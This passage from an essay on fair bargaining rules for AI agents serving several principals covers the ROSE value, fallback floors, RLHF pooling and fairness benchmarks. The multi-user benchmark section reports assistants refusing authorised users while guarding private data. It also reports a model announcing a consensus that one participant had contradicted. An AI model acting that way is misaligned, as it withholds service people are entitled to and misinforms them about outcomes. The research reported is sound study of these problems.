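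Commenters on the post also objected that a player who can commit in advance to any policy may have good reason to commit to a harsh one, so the threat isn't as empty as Diffractor supposes. They added that players would gain by changing their preferences before bargaining, until carrying out the threat really was their best response. One commenter suggested defining the fallback as whatever actually happens when talks fail, but nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoided.

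Diffractor later proposed a different rule on LessWrong, the ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction"). With two players who can pay each other, it works like this:

1. Decide at random who goes first.
2. The first player chooses an action and offers the other just enough money to respond in the way that maximises their total. The other would accept anything above what it could get by pleasing itself.
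3. The second player proposes the best joint plan overall, pays the first player what it would have extracted in step 2, and keeps the rest.
4. Each player's value is its average over the two possible orders.

Suppose Ana can now destroy $1,000 of Ben's utility whatever he does. If she uses this option when she goes first, the total falls by $1,000, but so does what Ben would get by pleasing himself. Ana can extract the difference between the two, which stays the same, so the option is worth nothing to her.

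The obvious extension to more players fails. Diffractor first used the Shapley value, which averages what each player adds to a group over all the orders in which the players could join. The result resisted threats, but it could give a player less than it could secure on its own, however the others acted. In the example, a group house contains a bomb that goes off unless somebody puts in a dollar. As a player, the bomb has a utility of 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, so it can always secure 0. Yet the formula gives it a value close to −1, so nobody pays enough and the house blows up. The value is that low because almost every group that includes the bomb takes on the cost of paying for it.

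Diffractor then replaced the division into two groups with an average over every order in which all the players could take their turns. This version gives every player at least what it can secure alone, and it still resists threats to destroy utility regardless of what the other player does. But a threat that harms Ben only if he refuses to give way can still earn Ana something, although the amount depends on how much she gains from it, not on how much it hurts him.

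The ROSE rule also applies when the players bargain over a fixed feasible set. It uses the fallbacks only to cap what each side can ask for. Suppose Ana and Ben both have fallbacks of 0 on the quarter circle. The ROSE rule, the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution all choose (7.07, 7.07). If Ana threatens to delete Ben's files, which would lower his fallback to −10, the Nash solution moves to (8.66, 5) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to (8, 6). The ROSE outcome stays at (7.07, 7.07) because Ana could already ask for the whole agent, so a worse fallback for Ben doesn't let her ask for more.

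Even when a good fallback acts as a cap, the other principal can gain by threatening to reduce it. With fallbacks of 2 for Ana and 8 for Ben, the ROSE outcome is about (4.35, 9.00). If Ana could disable Ben's own assistant and reduce his fallback to 0, the outcome would move to about (7.24, 6.90), leaving Ben with less than the 8 he could get from his assistant. To protect him, the agent has to measure his fallback before Ana can interfere with it.

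### Measuring from somewhere else

Other writers keep the guarantee but measure gains from a different point. Diskin and Felsenthal propose the least a party could get at any Pareto-optimal agreement, which happens to protect Ben from Ana's threat to delete his files. Efficient agreements on the quarter circle give him at least 0, so they would measure his gains from 0 rather than −10.

Besides the changes to Nash's axioms, a drawback of this reference point is that it depends on options that may never be chosen. If an efficient policy that gave Ana 10.1 and Ben −5 became available, Ben's reference point under the threat would drop to −5, even if neither of them wanted that policy.

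Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, asks why the parties should measure gains from the fallback rather than sacrifices from the ideal. He describes a negotiation in which each side picked the perspective that favoured it. A company 2,000 times the size of his own wanted 80% of a $5 million saving, arguing that it cared so much less about money that only such a split would benefit both sides equally. Nalebuff's side answered that if the money mattered so little, the larger company could easily give up 80%.

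The two perspectives give different results when the frontier isn't straight. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea would like all of it, while Abe wants only two thirds, and each values every bite equally up to the amount they want. If they apply Nash's axioms to gains, each gets half the serving, which gives Abe 75% of his ideal and Bea 50% of hers. If they apply the same axioms to sacrifices, Bea gets two thirds of the serving and Abe gets one third, which is half of what he wants.

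Nalebuff looks for solutions that give the same result either way. He shows that they must lie between relative utilitarianism and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with each party's utility scaled from its fallback to its ideal. For Abe and Bea, that leaves a wide range. Abe gets his full two thirds under relative utilitarianism, while each gets 60% of their ideal under Kalai–Smorodinsky. For Ana and Ben, the two solutions are nearly the same.

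Nalebuff's approach still protects fallbacks, because he excludes outcomes that either party would reject and measures each party's sacrifice only from an ideal that the other would accept. He weakens Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives by applying it only when every option lies between the parties' fallbacks and their ideals. The result is a range of outcomes, unless the parties adopt a further axiom to choose a point within it.

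### A floor slightly below the fallback

If the agent sets Ben's floor at 7.5 instead of 8, equal weights lead to (6.61, 7.5). The sum is 14.11, which recovers about 80% of the loss from the full guarantee. On Ben's scale, the concession is equivalent to a drop of five percentage points in his chance of getting his best outcome, so he can judge whether it is small without comparing himself to Ana.

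Lowering Ben's floor is worthwhile only if he is unlikely to leave. Ana gains 0.61 if he accepts the lower floor but loses 4 if he goes back to his own assistant, so the lower floor is better for her only if the chance of his leaving is below 13%. It increases the sum of both utilities only if that chance is below 3%. A principal who would lose utility by leaving, as with the exit penalty in the cake example, might accept a floor that is lower by the amount of that loss. If Ben can leave freely and the agent has only a rough estimate of his fallback, a floor slightly above the estimate is safer.

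Small concessions can also add up. If the result of each agreement becomes Ben's fallback for the next, and each agreement leaves him another 0.5 worse off, he is down to 3 after ten rounds. To prevent this, the principals need to fix the fallback once and apply the tolerance to the total loss.

### Compensation instead of a veto

Where payment is possible, a project can go ahead and the losers can then be compensated back up to their fallbacks. In the veto example, Cara can refuse the project, so she can bargain for a share of the total gain of 199. With money that everyone values equally, the Nash solution would give each of the three about 66. But if she has a right only to compensation, she ends up at exactly 0.

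Both versions guarantee that nobody falls below their fallback. Ana and Ben will prefer compensation because Cara then can't hold up the project to get a better price. But compensation lets others impose a loss on Cara and decide what that loss was worth.

Some economists approve a project if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. By that test, the agent can take on the project and leave Cara at −1, as it would if it maximised the plain sum.

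## What do people and AI developers choose when the two rules conflict?

Whether it is acceptable to leave Cara at −1 depends partly on what people consider a fair compromise, which researchers can test. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose among policies in cases where the plain sum and the Nash product give different results.

### Sum or product

Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. Depending on the case, the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit, the wait for an appointment or the travel time, or lengthened people's lives. In one example, proposal A cuts the cost of a visit by $51 for one group and by $1 for each of the other two. Proposal B cuts it by $1 for the first group and by $101 for each of the others. Proposal C cuts it by $51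 for everyone. The cuts add up to 53 for A, 203 for B and 153 for C, so B is best by the sum. Their products are 51, 10,201 and 132,651, so C is best by the product.

Earlier arguments about such rules often relied on a few hand-picked examples, so Moore and colleagues generated their examples by computer. When every effect was 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the product gave different answers in 162 of 19,657 cases, or 0.8%. When effects could be any whole number from 1 to 101, they gave different answers in about 17%.

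Some participants also saw charts that showed either the sum as the area of each proposal's bars or the product as the volume of a box. Only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed a qualifying test that included reading the charts. Moore and colleagues also gave the cases to GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, with written descriptions of the two calculations instead of charts. The table covers the cases with effects of 1, 51 or 101. Random guessing would score 33%.

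| Aid | People: product's choice | People: sum's choice | GPT-4: product's choice | People, when the rules agree | GPT-4, when the rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (sum) | 76% | 12% | 83% | 73% | 45% |
| Volume (product) | 67% | 18% | 93% | 64% | 65% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 90% | 76% | 45% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% | 88% | 42% | 40% |

When the rules selected different options, people chose the product's option at least three times as often as the sum's. Support for the product's option was highest with the area chart, which displays the sum, so the charts probably didn't create the preference. The results without charts are weaker. When both rules selected the same option, only 42% of participants without charts chose it, which suggests that many found the raw numbers hard to compare.

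Moore and colleagues don't assume that participants calculated products. Participants may have wanted an even result, so the researchers also tested a sum with a penalty for the average gap between groups. Participants preferred the product's choice whenever the two rules differed. But at penalty weights of 0.2 and 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rules never differed, so the data can't distinguish the product from a moderately inequality-averse sum. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that maximises the smallest benefit. For example, that rule would choose (40, 40, 40) over (30, 90, 90), while the product would choose (30, 90, 90).

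When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 never chose the option the sum recommended, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus chose it in two of 285 answers. But without the written descriptions, GPT-4 chose the option both rules recommended only 40% of the time. It could do both calculations when asked directly for the largest area or volume, but it didn't reliably apply the rules when asked for the best compromise.

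The experiment doesn't test the guarantee, because every proposal leaves every group at least $1 better off. A sum with floors would therefore choose B, just as the plain sum does. Participants who preferred C were objecting to one group gaining only $1 while the others gained $101. They would presumably object to a loss too, but the study didn't test this. Its results support dividing the gains more evenly, which goes further than protecting fallbacks.

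To see how often the rules conflict outside the laboratory, Moore and colleagues applied both to existing data. The rules gave different answers in 15% of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. They differed in 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine project, which asked people whom a self-driving car should save. These figures are rough because they depend heavily on the method for converting people's answers into utilities.

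All the participants were adults in the United States. The same three researchers wrote a conference paper on the question, *Perceptions of Compromise* (2024), so it isn't an independent replication. Malter and Metcalfe's *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral* reports contrasting results. In one of its two scenarios, over 80% of people considered the Nash outcome immoral, and in the other a plurality did. Both findings can be right, because the best compromise available may still seem immoral, for instance if one side owes its strong position to an unjust fallback.

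### Newer models as judges and allocators

GPT-4 chose from three options, whereas a shared agent usually has to come up with a policy itself. This difference affected the results when Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models problems that people had answered in a 2007 experiment. The task was to divide a few indivisible goods, sometimes along with money. People often chose the division that made utilities as equal as possible, but the models rarely did. They tended to favour total utility, and only GPT-4o used money effectively to reduce inequality. But when Hosseini and Khanna listed the possible divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the most equal one.

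Choosing equal outcomes doesn't guarantee that everyone gets at least their fallback either. In an example from Hosseini and Khanna, one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets the third good, the second person gets the first good and nobody gets the remaining one, both have a utility of 35. If the first person instead gets the first good and the second person gets the other two, their utilities are 45 and 65. If the second person could get 50 elsewhere, the equal division would leave them 15 worse off, even though the other division is better for both people.

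In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. They treated each task as a benefit to the model that received it, like paid work. They measured efficiency as the return on the cost of the tasks, and equality on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every recipient gets the same number of tasks. Random assignment scored 0.82 for equality, while the 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly towards maximising the group's output by default.

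That description may be too generous to the models. A simple rule that sends tasks to the recipients with the best record so far earned a return of 122, while the best model earned 69. The models gave up much of the equality without getting most of the output they could have gained by doing so. Threats and temptations in the prompt made their allocations more equal, so the leaning is not a stable principle.

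A third experiment comes closer to the question Ben would ask. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer as someone receiving a share, and compared their answers with those of 150 people who had judged the same cases. In a typical case, four pirates split ten items worth $236 in total to the pirate who is answering. This pirate gets items worth $73, more than a quarter of the total, and must say whether that share is acceptable. In other versions, the pirate decides whether to swap bundles with someone else.

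The models' answers matched those of the corresponding person between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model tested, matched 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. The models were stricter than people about which shares were fair, and much more likely to favour divisions in which nobody would rather have another's bundle. They almost never agreed to a swap that left them worse off and someone else better off, though people sometimes did. An assistant that judged offers for Ben by these standards might turn down divisions that he would accept.

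Even here, the pirates aren't told what they would have if they rejected the split, so they can compare their share only with the whole treasure or with other pirates' shares. The recipients in the other two experiments have no stated alternative either. These experiments therefore measure attitudes to inequality and total output, not whether a model would leave Ben worse off than he was on his own.

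### How pooled preferences become weights

Developers shape a model's judgements partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, the developer fits a single score to all the comparisons, and the model learns to produce high-scoring responses. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, warns that training a judge on pooled feedback in this way merges individually valid preferences into one signal.

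Pooling also sets weights, even if nobody chooses them. The developer fits the score by minimising the average error over all the comparisons. If Ana's colleagues supply 90% of them and Ben's supply 10%, that average is 0.9 times the average error for Ana's colleagues plus 0.1 times the average error for Ben's.

Fitting a single score to pooled comparisons can amount to taking a weighted sum of utilities. In the usual model of such comparisons, a person who values response X above response Y by d chooses X with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Suppose Ana's group makes 90% of the comparisons and values X above Y by 0.4, while Ben's group makes the other 10% and values Y above X by 1. The weighted sum is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.26 in favour of X. About 56.6% of the pooled comparisons favour X, and the single score that fits this percentage also puts X ahead by about 0.26.

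Pooled training behaves like a weighted sum when preferences are mild and more like a vote when they are strong. If Ben's group values Y above X by 5, the weighted sum favours Y by 0.14. But his colleagues can do no more than choose Y nearly every time, so 53.9% of the comparisons still favour X. The fitted score therefore puts X ahead by 0.16, even though Ben's group has much more to lose.

In both cases, the fallbacks have no effect. Ana can also get more weight by rating more responses. If she supplies twice as many comparisons as Ben, her weight is twice his, as it was when she doubled her utility scale, and an agent maximizing the weighted sum would choose (8.94, 4.47).

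People can also misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with existing methods, a single strategic participant can be enough to misalign the trained policy substantially. It also shows that any method that completely removes the incentive to misreport must, with k participants, perform k times worse than the best policy. The paper proposes a cautious rule based on medians that is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the number of people and comparisons grows, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

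### Agreement instead of aggregation

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the goal of satisfying people's combined preferences. They argue that these preferences may not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable, that optimising them is intractable, and that doing so gives people reasons to misreport them. They also argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, which would remove one of Harsanyi's premises.

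The alternatives they list include prioritarian methods, which give extra weight to the worse off, egalitarian methods, and contractualist methods, which look for principles that the affected parties can agree on. They propose that the stakeholders of each AI system negotiate norms for it, instead of aligning one powerful system with the preferences of all humanity.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also recommends agreement, arguing that fair deliberation prevents one party from imposing its view on the others. Since fully negotiating every decision would take too many resources, it proposes less demanding approximations, chosen to make good use of limited computing power.

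Agreement protects Ben's fallback only if he can refuse. If a company consults him about a system it will install anyway, he can influence the norms but not veto them. Approximating agreement carries a similar risk because it relies on someone's estimate of what Ben would accept. If that estimate ignores his assistant, the result may be a deal he would have refused.

### Training that protects groups

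Developers can also keep the preference data and change what they optimise. The method in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) calculates the error separately for each group, then minimises a mixture of the weighted average error and the worst-served group's error. A parameter sets the proportions, from 0, where only the average counts, to 1, where only the worst-served group does. The paper proposes the mixture because attending only to the worst-served group can hurt average performance.

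Raising the worst-off group does not guarantee that every group gets at least its fallback. Suppose Ana and Ben stand for two groups. An agent that maximises the lower of their two utilities chooses (7.07, 7.07), which leaves Ben below his fallback of 8. If it instead maximises the smaller of their gains over their fallbacks, it chooses the equal-gains outcome, (3.40, 9.40), which protects both. Group-robust training does not take fallbacks into account. It also measures how well the model fits a group's choices, which is only a rough guide to how much the group benefits.

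A Nash product has the same weakness if it multiplies raw scores. On the quarter circle, the product of Ana's and Ben's utilities is also highest at (7.07, 7.07). It protects Ben only if the developer first subtracts his fallback and rules out negative gains. Moore and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers trained a language model to write statements that people with different views could endorse. The researchers ranked candidate statements by the sum, the Nash product and the smallest predicted agreement. All three methods improved on a model that ignored individual preferences, but the differences among them were small.

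Of these approaches, only floors relative to a baseline, like those Wojtowicz and colleagues tested, guarantee a stated level. A developer replacing an existing system could use that system as the baseline. The developer would also have to decide whether to apply the floor to each person or to each group's average, because the average for Ben's department can rise while Ben loses.

### Forbidden acts

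Rules about what an agent may do offer a different kind of protection. A developer might, for example, prohibit any business that deploys its model from having the model deceive customers, however much the business would gain. Such a rule resembles a floor because no weight on the business's utility can override it. But the rule doesn't depend on anyone's utility, so an assistant could obey it and still serve Ben so badly that he would be better off on his own.

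The law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees and lawyers who must act in their clients' interests, relies largely on duties of this kind. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains how it might apply to AI systems. A trustee who manages an estate for three heirs has a duty of impartiality, which means balancing their interests without self-interest or favouritism, but not necessarily treating them equally. Company directors may even change the weights they give to different classes of shareholders as circumstances change. The duty therefore doesn't fix the weights or guarantee each heir a minimum.

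Benthall and Shekman also list more specific duties that legal scholars have proposed for digital services, such as not exposing principals to privacy harms and not letting conflicts of interest influence an AI assistant. Some such protections are already law. The European Union's Data Governance Act bars services that manage people's data for them from using it for anything else, even if another use would benefit most of their customers.

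One justification for fiduciary duties comes closer to guaranteeing that no one ends up below their fallback. Some legal scholars see these duties as filling gaps in contracts that were too costly to write in full, with courts applying the standards that a full negotiation would have produced. On that view, a policy that left Ben worse off than with no contract would be hard to defend, since he wouldn't have signed a contract that allowed it. The court would still need to know what Ben could have got elsewhere.

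### One assistant, several users

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as assistants to several simulated users. In their formal model, the assistant maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with weights set by someone else, subject to hard rules about rank and access. It may not satisfy a junior user's request at the expense of a senior user's conflicting request, and it may reveal private information only to authorised users.

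In the test of rank, a chief executive might order that development of a model stop while an engineer asks to continue it. The correct response is to follow the chief executive, however much the engineer loses. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

In the test of access, the assistant guarded confidential data such as salaries. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness to authorised users. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.1 for usefulness, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. The assistants protected one user's information partly by refusing others who were entitled to see it. A rule that forbids disclosure doesn't prevent this, because it sets no minimum level of service.

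The third test comes closest to an individual floor. The assistant had to schedule a meeting at a time that suited every required attendee, so one person's conflict ruled out a slot, however convenient it was for everyone else. Availability is much easier to establish, though, than how well each person would do with their own assistant. The best model at this task, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases, succeeding in 85.2% when participants stated their full availability and 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it. Weaker models needed more rounds to gather everyone's constraints. Llama 3 70B often settled on a time before asking for missing information, and it once announced a consensus although a participant had stated a conflict.

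Yang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to training, because developers normally train language models to treat all instructions as coming from one user. The interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different users, so they had to combine everyone's messages into a single user turn and label each message with its sender. They suggest enforcing access rules with checks outside the model. They also warn that the fixed hierarchy is only a feature of the benchmark, and that users of a real assistant should be able to contest its decisions. They leave to future work the question of how to weigh users' interests beyond the fixed rules in their tests.

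A brief search in October 2026 found no assistant serving several users that estimates what each could get without it and rejects any policy that would leave someone with less. The agent that Desai and colleagues built adjusts its weights to its principals' beliefs but doesn't consider what they could get without it. The floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested come closest, but the tests used recorded preferences, not an assistant whose users could leave.
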